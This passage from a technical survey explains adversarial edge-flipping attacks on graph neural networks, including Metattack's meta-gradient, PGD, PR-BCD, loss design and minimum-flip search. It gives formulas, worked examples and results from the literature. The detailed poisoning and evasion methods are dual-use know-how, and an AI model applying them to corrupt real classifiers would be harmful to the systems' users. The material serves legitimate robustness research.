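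The attacker also has to choose $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$. The aim is to cause errors on the unlabelled papers, but the attacker doesn't know their true classes, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. Meta-Train uses the loss on the labelled papers, because a model that does badly on its own training data will probably do badly elsewhere too. Its weakness is that an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still make many errors on other papers. Meta-Self first trains a model on the clean graph, uses it to guess the missing labels, and then measures the loss on the unlabelled papers against those guesses. Training still uses only the real labels.

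### The meta-gradient

Instead of doing 3.9 million training runs, the attacker can treat the graph as a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate, and differentiate the final loss with respect to it. Metattack uses this meta-gradient to degrade training, whereas machine-learning researchers had previously used meta-gradients to find settings that improve it.

Suppose training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, starting from random weights $\theta_0$:

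$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_t, A).$$

The training loss depends on the graph, so every step does too, and the final weights $\theta_T$ are a function of $A$. For one entry of the matrix, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{dA_{uv}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}} + \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta_T)\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA_{uv}}.$$

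The first term on the right is the ordinary gradient that FGA uses. It measures how the loss responds to the edge if the weights stay as they are. The second term covers the effect through training. It multiplies the sensitivity of the loss to each weight by the amount that the edge would have moved that weight by the end of training. That amount builds up step by step:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA_{uv}} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA_{uv}} - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial A_{uv}}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_t, A) + H_t\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dA_{uv}}\right), \qquad \frac{d\theta_0}{dA_{uv}} = 0.$$

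The first term in the bracket is the edge's direct effect on the slope that step $t$ follows. The second term is its indirect effect, since the edge has already shifted the weights in earlier steps. $H_t$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, measures how the slope changes with that shift. The sum starts at zero because the random initial weights don't depend on the graph.

A model with a single weight shows what the training term adds. A labelled paper has evidence +1, and the model should give it a score of 1. The attacker considers an edge of strength $a$ from this paper to one with evidence −1, which would change the labelled paper's combined evidence to $1 - a$. (Adding the evidence instead of averaging it keeps the arithmetic short.) The score is the evidence times the weight $\theta$, so the training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\theta(1-a) - 1\right)^2$. Training starts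 at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. The attacker wants to lower the score of a distant unlabelled paper, which has evidence +1 and therefore gets the score $\theta$. The new edge is too far away to change that paper's evidence, so the ordinary gradient is exactly zero, but the meta-gradient is nonzero because the edge changes the value of $\theta$ that training produces.

| Training steps | Score without the edge | Change predicted from the meta-gradient | Exact change |
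|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

At full strength, the edge cancels the labelled paper's evidence, so the model learns nothing and the score stays at 0. The meta-gradient's prediction is exact after one training step, too small after two, and has the wrong sign after three. It gets worse because a very weak edge removes only a little of the labelled paper's evidence, and with enough training the model compensates with a larger weight, which raises the other paper's score. The meta-gradient detects an influence that the ordinary gradient misses, but it is no better at predicting the effect of a jump from 0 to 1, and it depends on how long the surrogate trains.

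Backpropagation runs from the final loss back through every training step. The second derivatives at step $t$ depend on the weights at that step, so the attacker has to store all the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$. Memory use is therefore proportional to $N^2 + T\,|\theta|$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. On Cora-ML, a surrogate with one weight matrix has 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 weights, so 100 training steps add about two million numbers to the 7.9 million entries of the adjacency matrix. As graphs get larger, the $N^2$ term becomes the main obstacle. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card, unless the attacker rules out most pairs of nodes in advance.

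### The algorithm and its shortcuts

The surrogate is Nettack's linearised GCN, except that it keeps the softmax step. Meta-Self then works as follows.

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and predict the missing labels.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate for $T$ steps on the current graph, using only the real labels.
3. Compute the loss on the unlabelled papers against the predicted labels, and backpropagate through all $T$ steps to get a meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
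4. Multiply each meta-gradient by $(1 - 2A_{uv})$, so that the scores of existing edges refer to deletion.
5. Make the highest-scoring flip that the rules allow.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The attack must stay within its budget, pass Nettack's degree test and never remove a node's last edge. With a budget of 5% of the edges, it can make 399 edge flips on Cora-ML. Each flip takes 100 training steps, so one attack takes about 40,000.

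The simplest way to reduce computation is to drop the training term. This first-order version still trains the surrogate but treats the final weights as constants, so it is an ordinary gradient attack that retrains the surrogate between flips.

Zügner and Günnemann also tried a less drastic approximation, which adds up ordinary gradients from the whole training run:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta_t, A) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}(\theta_t, A)\Big].$$

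Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the loss against the predicted labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. A-Meta-Train has $\lambda = 1$ and A-Meta-Both has $\lambda = 0.5$. The attacker treats each $\theta_t$ as a constant, and so can discard it after use and needs no second derivatives, but the running time stays about the same. The sum is based on the intuition that an edge that would have raised the loss throughout training is a better choice than one that would raise it only at the end, and is not derived from the meta-gradient.

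### The 2019 results

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes in each graph and used $T = 100$. They repeated each attack on five random splits and trained every victim ten times on each changed graph. For comparison, they ran DICE, an older method that deletes random edges within classes and inserts random edges between classes. Unlike the other attackers, DICE had access to all the true labels. They also ran Nettack repeatedly on randomly chosen nodes, but it finished within three days only on CiteSeer. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that the GCN misclassified after changes to 5% of the edges.

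| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First-order shortcut | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Nettack on random nodes | – | 31.9 | – |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Meta-gradient with true labels | 21.0 | 34.2 | 25.6 |

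On Cora-ML, Meta-Self caused about 200 extra errors with 399 flips. On CiteSeer, the GCN did worse after the attack than a simple classifier that looked only at each paper's words, so using the citations now lowered accuracy. The first-order shortcut, which lacks the training term, did almost no damage on the citation networks, less even than DICE's random choices.

The attack's effect depends heavily on its budget. Changing 1% of the edges with Meta-Self raised the error on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.0%, which is within the margin of error, but changing 10% raised it to 34.5%. At 10%, Meta-Train overtook Meta-Self on both Cora-ML (37.3% against 34.5%) and PolBlogs (28.7% against 26.1%), so neither substitute for the true labels is always better.

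The averaged approximations came close to the full meta-gradient in some columns and fell far behind in others. Gaps of a point or two may not mean much, since A-Meta-Both scored 20.7% on Cora-ML in this comparison and 22.5% in another in the same paper. On PubMed, a graph of about 20,000 papers, the version with $\lambda = 0$, which needs less computation, raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, while DICE raised it to 15.3%.

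The effect on other models was uneven. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised Column Network's error from 17.3% to 20.3% and DeepWalk's from 20.3% to 28.1%. On PolBlogs, it raised DeepWalk's error from 5.3% to 59.0%, above the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. On CiteSeer, Meta-Self left DeepWalk's error unchanged, while DICE raised it by about four percentage points.

An attacker who sees only part of the graph also gets mixed results. Zügner and Günnemann ran the attack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes and copied the flips into the full graph, with a budget of 10%. The GCN's error rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on CiteSeer.

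### How the flips spoil training

The swap of weights and graphs on Cora-ML showed that Metattack does almost all its damage through the learned weights. Only the training term of the meta-gradient can account for this damage, which explains why the first-order shortcut did so badly. Zügner and Günnemann changed a quarter of the edges for the swap, so the proportions may differ with 5% of edges changed.

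Some later work goes further and treats poisoning as the more damaging kind of attack in general. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) focuses on poisoning for this reason. The swap doesn't support such a general claim, because Metattack chose its edges to spoil training, and an attacker who faced fixed weights would have chosen different ones.

On Cora-ML, most of Meta-Self's changes were insertions between papers of different classes (71.4%) or deletions between papers of the same class (15.3%). The other 13.3% were insertions within a class (9.4%) and deletions between classes (3.9%). The main pattern can't explain why the attack is strong, because DICE follows it without exception, using the true labels, and reached an error of only 18.0%. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the inserted edges with the original ones by the distance between the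 two papers, their number of citations and the edge's position in the network. They found only slight differences and left open what makes these particular edges so harmful.

In *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) ran Metattack on CiteSeer with 10% of the papers labelled and a budget of 5%. On average, 177.5 of the attack's flips joined or separated a labelled and an unlabelled paper, 4.5 involved two labelled papers, and 0.5 involved two unlabelled ones, even though about 81% of all pairs consist of two unlabelled papers. The attack made nearly one flip for every labelled paper in the graph. Although the budget was only 5%, the flips between labelled and unlabelled papers came to 29% of the edges that originally joined such papers.

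Yoon and colleagues traced this concentration to the training term. They measured the two parts of the meta-gradient separately and found that the ordinary gradient was about equally large for all kinds of pairs, while the training term was much larger for pairs that included a labelled paper. This makes sense because the training loss covers only labelled papers, so an edge far from all of them doesn't affect it. When they removed the training term by fixing the surrogate's weights in advance, more flips fell between unlabelled papers, but the attack became much weaker.

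This finding conflicts with the earlier *DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021), which argued that Metattack should behave much like Nettack, linking papers that have few citations and giving them more neighbours in common. Its derivation treats the graph's effect on the weights as a constant and so drops the term that determines where the flips go. The paper also reports telling attacked from clean samples with an accuracy of around 0.9 from a single structural attribute, and this result doesn't depend on the derivation.

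Yoon and colleagues regard Metattack's preference for labelled papers as a bias that makes it miss useful flips elsewhere. In their attack, Metacon, the surrogate also learns from unlabelled papers. An extra loss trains it to give a paper similar predictions on the original graph and on a slightly altered copy, and to tell different papers apart. With 5% of the edges changed, the faster version of Metacon lowered the GCN's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points more than Metattack did on four graphs, a small improvement. Two attacks without a meta-gradient placed about two-thirds of their flips between unlabelled papers and did far less damage than Metattack, so Metattack's concentration on labelled papers looks more like the source of its strength than a defect.

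### Signs that the search misses better attacks

The last row of the results table shows a version of the attack that measured its loss against the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, which Meta-Self has to guess. On PolBlogs it did better than Meta-Self, as expected. On Cora-ML it reached an error of only 21.0%, against 24.5% for Meta-Self, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Both attackers could choose from the same set of changed graphs, so the attacker with the true labels could have chosen Meta-Self's more damaging graphs, but its search failed to find them.

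Zügner and Günnemann also reran Meta-Self with a surrogate trained for only 10 steps instead of 100, which gives a cruder estimate of the effect of training. The attack became weaker on CiteSeer, where the error fell from 34.6% to 29.9%, and on PolBlogs, where it fell from 22.5% to 17.4%. On Cora-ML, however, the cruder estimate led to a more damaging graph, raising the error by about five points to 29.7%.

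They also let the attacker change both words and edges on CiteSeer, with the same total number of changes. The attacker could still choose to change only edges, so the best possible attack can't have become weaker. Yet the greedy search used part of its budget on words, and the error at a budget of 10% fell slightly, from 38.6% to 37.2%. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a word change does less damage than an edge change but counts the same toward the budget.

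In all three cases, the most harmful graph damaged the model at least somewhat more than the graph the search returned. Low damage from Metattack therefore doesn't rule out a more harmful set of changes. Ruling that out would take a proof of the kind that *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) works towards.

### Errors in the meta-gradient

*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) examines why the search goes wrong. One error, which also occurs in attacks on single nodes, is that the gradient at an edge's current strength poorly predicts the effect of changing that strength all the way from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0.

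Another error comes from the surrogate's random starting weights. Liu and colleagues retrained the surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradient averaged about 0.007 for one edge and 0.004 for the other, and flipping the first did more damage. But the two ranges overlapped, so an attacker who trained the surrogate only once per flip, as Metattack does, could easily have ranked the two edges in the wrong order.

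The gradients are also sensitive to small changes in the data. For one edge in Citeseer, Liu and colleagues saw the gradient fluctuate when they added random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to the word features of the edge's two papers and their neighbours.

Their attack, AtkSE, has a remedy for each problem. It averages the gradient over five noisy copies of the data and adds 80% of the previous round's gradient, which smooths out the effect of random starting weights without extra computation. It then takes the 64 best candidate flips and averages each one's gradient at five strengths between 0 and 1, much as integrated gradients do. The surrogate doesn't retrain at those intermediate strengths, so this step improves the estimate of a flip's effect when the weights are fixed, but not of its effect on training. When Liu and colleagues removed the remedies one at a time, removing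 the carried-over gradient hurt the attack most often.

An attack can also waste its budget because of the loss it tries to raise. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) points out a flaw in the cross-entropy loss, which Metattack uses. For a node to which the model gives probability $p$ of belonging to the right class (or the class that the attacker takes to be right), this loss is $-\log p$. The size of its slope is $1/p$, so a node with $p = 0.1$ has a weight of 10 in the attacker's gradient, while a node with $p = 0.4$ has a weight of 2.5. The model has probably misclassified the first node already, and lowering $p$ to 0.05 gains the attacker nothing. Each edge flip that lowers $p$ also increases the node's weight, which attracts more flips. Their attack, GraD, aims to lower $p$ itself, which removes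 the extra weight.

AtkSE and GraD clearly beat Meta-Self when their designers tested them on GCNs. Yoon and colleagues later retested all three, along with Metacon. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN lost when each attack changed 5% of the edges.

| Tested by | Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Meta-Self | 5.9 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 19.6 |
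| Liu and colleagues | AtkSE | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 23.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | GraD | 10.3 | 9.0 | 14.1 | 25.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Meta-Self | 6.7 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 18.4 |
| Yoon and colleagues | AtkSE | 4.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 16.3 |
| Yoon and colleagues | GraD | 6.8 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 19.9 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Metacon (faster version) | 8.3 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

In the retest, AtkSE was weaker than Meta-Self on every graph, and GraD was about equal to it. Liu and colleagues had tested GraD on the whole networks, whereas Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected part of each. That might explain some of the difference in results, but hardly a drop from 10.4 points to 1.9. In each study the strongest attack overall was the one its own team had designed, so Metacon's small lead also deserves caution until another team repeats the test. The errors in the meta-gradient are well documented,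 but how much an attacker gains by correcting them is much less certain.

None of these corrections addresses the fact that the attack chooses one flip at a time. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) computed the loss for pairs of flips and found many cases where two flips have one effect separately and the opposite effect together. The paper studied evasion, where the weights are fixed. There is no obvious reason poisoning would be easier, since flips there can also interact through training.

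### Meta-gradients beyond node classification

Researchers continue to use Metattack and its central idea in new settings. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, extended meta-gradient poisoning to models that predict missing edges, and summed the attack loss over the whole training run instead of measuring it only at the end. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses Metattack-altered graphs to poison language models that take graph data as input. Meta-gradients can also help protect a graph. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) describes a defence that uses a meta-gradient to generate a substitute for a private training graph. It searches for edges that would let a newly trained model predict about as accurately as one trained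 on the original.

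## Choosing many edges at once: relaxed optimisation

FGA, Nettack and Metattack choose flips one at a time. This kind of search can easily miss two flips that do harm only in combination, and it doesn't go back to check whether an earlier flip is still a good use of the budget. An attacker can instead optimise all the flips together by giving every possible flip a weight between 0 and 1, adjusting all the weights at once by following the gradient, and converting them into a set of actual flips only at the end.

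### Projected gradient descent

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, built an attack of this kind on projected gradient descent (PGD), a general method for optimising under constraints. Let $p_{uv}$ be the weight of the flip between nodes $u$ and $v$. The relaxed graph then has the entries

$$A'_{uv} = A_{uv} + (1 - 2A_{uv})\,p_{uv}.$$

A weight of 0.3 gives an absent edge a strength of 0.3 and reduces an existing edge to 0.7. The budget becomes a limit on the sum of the weights:

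$$0 \le p_{uv} \le 1, \qquad \sum_{u<v} p_{uv} \le \Delta.$$

Each round starts with a gradient step. If $p$ is the list of all the weights and $\eta_t$ is the step size, the attacker computes

$$a = p^{(t-1)} + \eta_t\,\nabla_p \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}.$$

This raises the weights of flips that increase the attacker's loss and lowers the others. The result may break the rules, with entries below 0 or above 1 or a total above the budget, so the attacker replaces it with the closest list of weights that obeys them. This is the projection, and Xu and colleagues proved that it has a simple form:

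$$\Pi(a) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{clip}(a) & \text{if } \sum \mathrm{clip}(a) \le \Delta, \\ \mathrm{clip}(a - \mu) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here clip sets negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1, and $\mu$ is the positive number that makes the clipped weights add up to $\Delta$. Suppose there are five possible flips and a budget of 2.

| Flip | After the gradient step | After clipping only | After subtracting 0.25 and clipping |
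|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.7 | 2 |

Clipping alone leaves a total of 2.7, which is over budget. Subtracting 0.25 from every entry first brings the total down to 2. The total can only fall as $\mu$ grows, so the attacker can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. In this example, 12 halvings are enough to find $\mu$ to within 0.001.

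Subtracting $\mu$ lets PGD revise an early choice. A flip that stops being useful gains little weight from the gradient but still loses $\mu$ whenever the total exceeds the budget, so its weight gradually shifts to flips that help more.

### From weights to a real graph

After the last round, many weights may still lie between 0 and 1. The attacker treats them as probabilities and draws random sets of flips. In the example, flip 1 is certain, flip 2 has a probability of 0.65 and flip 3 a probability of 0.35. A draw consists of flips 1 and 2 with probability 0.42, flips 1 and 3 with probability 0.12, flip 1 alone with probability 0.23, and all three, which would exceed the budget, with probability 0.23. Xu and colleagues draw 20 sets, discard any that are over budget, and keep the one that causes the most errors. With 20 draws, the pair of flips 1 and 3 has a 93% chance of appearing at least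 once, so the attacker will probably test it even though flip 2 has a higher weight than flip 3.

An attack may cause fewer errors on the real graph than on the relaxed one. In the earlier averaging example, a node had total evidence of 3 over three items. Suppose there are two such nodes in distant parts of the graph, and the attacker can join each one to a node with evidence −7. An edge of strength $a$ gives a margin of $(3 - 7a)/(3 + a)$, which is negative once $a$ exceeds 3/7. With a budget of 1, the attacker can add an edge of strength 1/2 at each node and cause two errors in the relaxed graph, but a single flip in the real graph can cause only one. Mujkanovic and colleagues list this relaxation gap as one of the two main drawbacks of PGD, along with its poor scaling to large graphs.

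Xu and colleagues tested PGD on GCNs with fixed weights, changing 5% of the edges over 200 rounds. They tried two losses, cross-entropy and the margin-based Carlini–Wagner loss. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that the GCN misclassified. The greedy attack in it is a version of Meta-Self that doesn't retrain the surrogate.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 18.2 | 28.9 |
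| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner | 27.8 | 37.1 |

Meta-Self performs poorly here because it is designed to disrupt training, and the model is not trained after the attack. The greedy attack is the fairer comparison, and PGD beat it by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

A greedy attack computes one gradient per flip, so it needs more gradients as the budget grows, while the number of rounds in PGD doesn't depend on the budget. But as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, one greedy run with a large budget also gives the attack for every smaller budget, since the attacker can stop early. PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

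### PR-BCD and the memory problem

PGD keeps a weight for every pair of nodes, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues compared the memory needed to store the full adjacency matrix, at four bytes per entry, with the memory needed to list only the existing edges.

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
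| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers 100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack needs several times more memory than the matrix. It needs about 20 GB on PubMed, and Geisler and colleagues extrapolated that it would need roughly one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, on Papers 100M.

Ordinary GNN software avoids the problem by storing only existing edges, but an attacker can't do this, because most of the useful flips are insertions and computing the gradient for an absent edge requires an entry for that edge. However, the final attack makes at most $\Delta$ flips, so almost all the weights will end up at zero. Geisler and colleagues therefore keep only a small, changing sample of the weights in their attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD).

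1. Draw a block of $b$ pairs of nodes at random and set their weights to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these weights only, and project them onto the budget as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs with positive weights and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half the weights are positive, drop the smallest as well, so that half the block is new.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining weights with smaller steps.
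5. Draw real graphs from the weights and return the best one within the budget.

The attack needs memory proportional to $b$ on top of what the model uses. The block has to be larger than the budget, but it can be far smaller than the number of pairs.

On a large graph, the attack never examines most of the possible flips. Products has about 2.9 trillion pairs of nodes, so a block of ten million would contain one pair in 290,000. The method can still work because many different flips do harm, so the attacker doesn't need to find them all. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as much damage as full PGD over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes more. On larger graphs, a small block weakened the attack, although running it for more rounds partly made up for this.

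The global attack on Products reduced the GNN's accuracy to below 60% by changing about 2% of the edges. A network that ignores the edges is about as accurate as the attacked GNN. On arXiv, training a GCN and then attacking it for 500 rounds took less than two minutes.

For Papers 100M, the largest graph, even running an ordinary GNN is difficult, because several rounds of averaging can draw in a huge neighbourhood. Geisler and colleagues used PPRGo, a model that averages only once, over the nodes that matter most to the target. It ranks nodes by personalised PageRank, the share of time a random walker would spend at each node if it kept returning to the target. When the attacker changes the target's edges, a formula gives its new PageRank values directly, and the attacker can differentiate that formula. Memory use then depends on the block size and the number of nodes PPRGo keeps for each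 target, not on the size of the graph. The targeted attack fitted into 11 GB and took less than 10 seconds per round. With a budget of a quarter of the target's edges, it succeeded on around 90% of targets.

Geisler and colleagues also built a greedy version, GR-BCD, which immediately flips the highest-scoring pairs in each block. On Cora-ML with 10% of the edges changed, it reduced a GCN's accuracy to 62.2%, compared with 64.5% for PR-BCD and 66.2% for full PGD. So joint optimisation doesn't always beat greedy search. The greedy attack in this test used a better loss than cross-entropy, and the choice of loss matters a great deal.

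### Which nodes the loss favours

In a targeted attack, the loss only has to measure how close one prediction is to changing. Cross-entropy does this imperfectly because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. If the model assigns them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, its prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. If it assigns 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, its prediction is wrong, but the loss is lower, at 0.80. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the margin in targeted attacks.

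A global attack has the further problem of dividing one budget among thousands of nodes. The gradient adds up the effects of each flip on all of them, and the slope of the loss decides how much each node counts. Geisler and colleagues compared several losses, including these four, where $m$ is the margin in raw scores and $p$ is the probability of the right class:

- cross-entropy, $-\log p$;
- Carlini–Wagner, $\min(-m, 0)$;
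- masked cross-entropy, which averages $-\log p$ over correctly classified nodes only;
- tanh margin, $\tanh(-m)$.

For a model with two classes, the slopes are easy to calculate. The table shows how strongly each loss responds to a small change in a node's margin. (For masked cross-entropy, it leaves out the division by the number of nodes.)

| Node's margin | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
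|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (clearly wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −0.5 (just wrong) | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 (just right) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

As the cross-entropy column shows, this loss gives the most weight to nodes that are already badly misclassified, a flaw that the GraD paper later pointed out in Metattack. When Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges, much of the budget therefore went to nodes that were misclassified from the start. In some runs the loss kept rising while the accuracy recovered almost to its original level.

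The Carlini–Wagner loss has zero slope for misclassified nodes but the same slope for every correctly classified one, so an attacker could use the whole budget on very confident predictions without changing any of them. If the nodes don't influence one another and the number of edge flips needed to change a prediction grows with its margin, the best plan is to attack the nodes with the smallest positive margins first. Geisler and colleagues proved that a loss leads to this plan if it has zero slope for misclassified nodes and a steeper slope for small positive margins than for large ones. Masked cross-entropy meets both conditions when there are two classes.

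Masked cross-entropy worked well in a greedy attack but brought hardly any improvement in PGD. Once a node is misclassified, the loss gives no gradient to support the edge flips that caused the error, while the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from their weights. The weights shrink until the prediction becomes correct again and the gradient becomes nonzero, so the node goes back and forth across the decision boundary. The tanh margin avoids this because its slope is still large just past the boundary, so the attack keeps pushing the node further across. The loss then flattens out, and the attack can use its budget on other nodes.

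The choice of loss makes a large difference. In a greedy attack on 10% of Cora-ML's edges, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 73.6% with cross-entropy, 70.9% with Carlini–Wagner, 65.3% with the tanh margin and 64.1% with masked cross-entropy. Masked cross-entropy therefore did twice the damage of cross-entropy with the same search and budget. This advantage depends on the budget being too tight to flip most of the fragile nodes. With a larger budget, putting more weight on the confident nodes can help, and on arXiv a loss that does this was slightly stronger than the tanh margin at budgets above 7.5%.

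### Using certificates to choose targets

The margin is only a rough guide to how many flips a node can withstand. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, took their guide from certificates, which researchers had developed for defence. A certificate can give a node a certified size $K$, a number of flips that provably cannot change its prediction. Wang and colleagues multiply each node's loss by

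$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{aK}},$$

where $a$ is a setting that they usually keep at 1. A node with $K = 0$ has a weight of 0.5, one with $K = 1$ has 0.27, and one with $K = 3$ has 0.05. The attacker can use these weights in almost any existing attack. To estimate $K$, Wang and colleagues run the model on 200 randomly altered copies of the graph and count how often each prediction stays correct, and they repeat this every ten rounds. Strictly speaking, the certificate applies to a majority vote over such copies and not to the GCN itself, so $K$ is a hint about the GCN's weak points and proves nothing about them.

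On Cora, with 20% of the edges changed, the weights lowered accuracy after the PGD attack from 71% to 66% with cross-entropy and from 74% to 70% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Wang and colleagues report these as relative gains of 7.0% and 5.6%. Weights based on a node's degree lowered accuracy by only one or two points, and random weights weakened the attack, so the certified size seems to contain useful information.

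It is less clear how much the certificate-based weights add to a well-tuned attack. Geisler and colleagues had found that both base losses divide a budget poorly, and a better loss might bring some of the same gain without any certificate. The base attack also did less damage than in its original tests. Xu and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 22 points, while Wang and colleagues' version of PGD, with the same share of edges, lowered it by about 13 points without the weights and 18 with them. The two teams used different numbers of labelled papers, which may explain part of the difference.

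### Searching for the fewest flips

All the attacks so far take the budget as given. If an attack with ten flips succeeds, the attacker doesn't learn whether two would have been enough. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest number of flips that changes a node's prediction:

$$\min_{A'} \sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv} - A'_{uv}\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_v(A') < 0.$$

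PGD can't solve this directly, because its projection relies on a simple limit on the weights, and the set of graphs that fool a GNN has no simple shape. The MiBTack attack instead alternates between two easier steps. It first updates the weights for the current budget, considering only flips at the target. Its projection subtracts the $(\Delta+1)$-th largest weight from all the weights, so that at most $\Delta$ stay positive. With the five flips from the earlier example and a budget of 2, it would subtract 0.6 and keep flips 1 and 2. MiBTack then makes every flip whose weight is still positive, which avoids random sampling, and checks the model's prediction.

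The second step changes the budget. After a success, MiBTack cuts it by 10% or by one flip, whichever is more, and after a failure raises it in the same way, so the budget moves up and down around the point where the attack starts to work. The search continues with shrinking steps for up to 800 rounds after it first reaches that point, and returns the smallest successful set of flips.

The starting point also affects how many flips an attack needs. A node often has several wrong classes with similarly tiny probabilities, and the most probable one isn't necessarily the easiest to reach. MiBTack tries one flip toward each wrong class and starts in the direction that lowers the margin most. For 250 target papers on Cora, the full method needed 330 flips in total. It needed 364 without this way of choosing the start, and 385 with a greedy search in place of the adjustable budget.

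Zhang and colleagues also let FGA and Nettack continue until each target was misclassified. The table gives the total number of flips for 250 targets. SGC is a GCN without the ReLU step, and APPNP averages over a larger neighbourhood.

| Graph and model | FGA | Nettack | MiBTack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs, GCN | 2,038 | 2,011 | 1,961 |
| PubMed, GCN | 357 | 354 | 348 |
| PubMed, SGC | 368 | 359 | 364 |
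| PubMed, APPNP | 529 | 514 | 527 |

In the last two rows Nettack used fewer flips than MiBTack, so MiBTack missed the true minimum for at least one node in each case. Its result is an upper bound. If it finds three flips that work, two might also be enough. Flips away from the target, which it doesn't consider, could lower the number further. The result is certain to be exact only when a single flip changes a correct prediction, since no attack can use fewer. That must have happened often on PubMed, where changing the GCN's prediction took an average of 1.4 flips per target.

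These numbers are only upper bounds, but they still show differences between nodes that a fixed budget would hide. Nodes with more edges tended to need more flips, though for many nodes the attack needed fewer flips than half the number of their neighbours. The GCN's average confidence was higher than its accuracy on the nodes that were easiest to attack, and lower than its accuracy on the most resistant ones.

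### Relaxed poisoning attacks

The weights can also describe changes to a training graph. Xu and colleagues tried this by alternating a few steps of training on the relaxed graph with a PGD step on the flips. Like Metattack's first-order shortcut, each PGD step misses most of the effect that an edge has through training. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the method was weaker than running an evasion attack and training on the perturbed graph.

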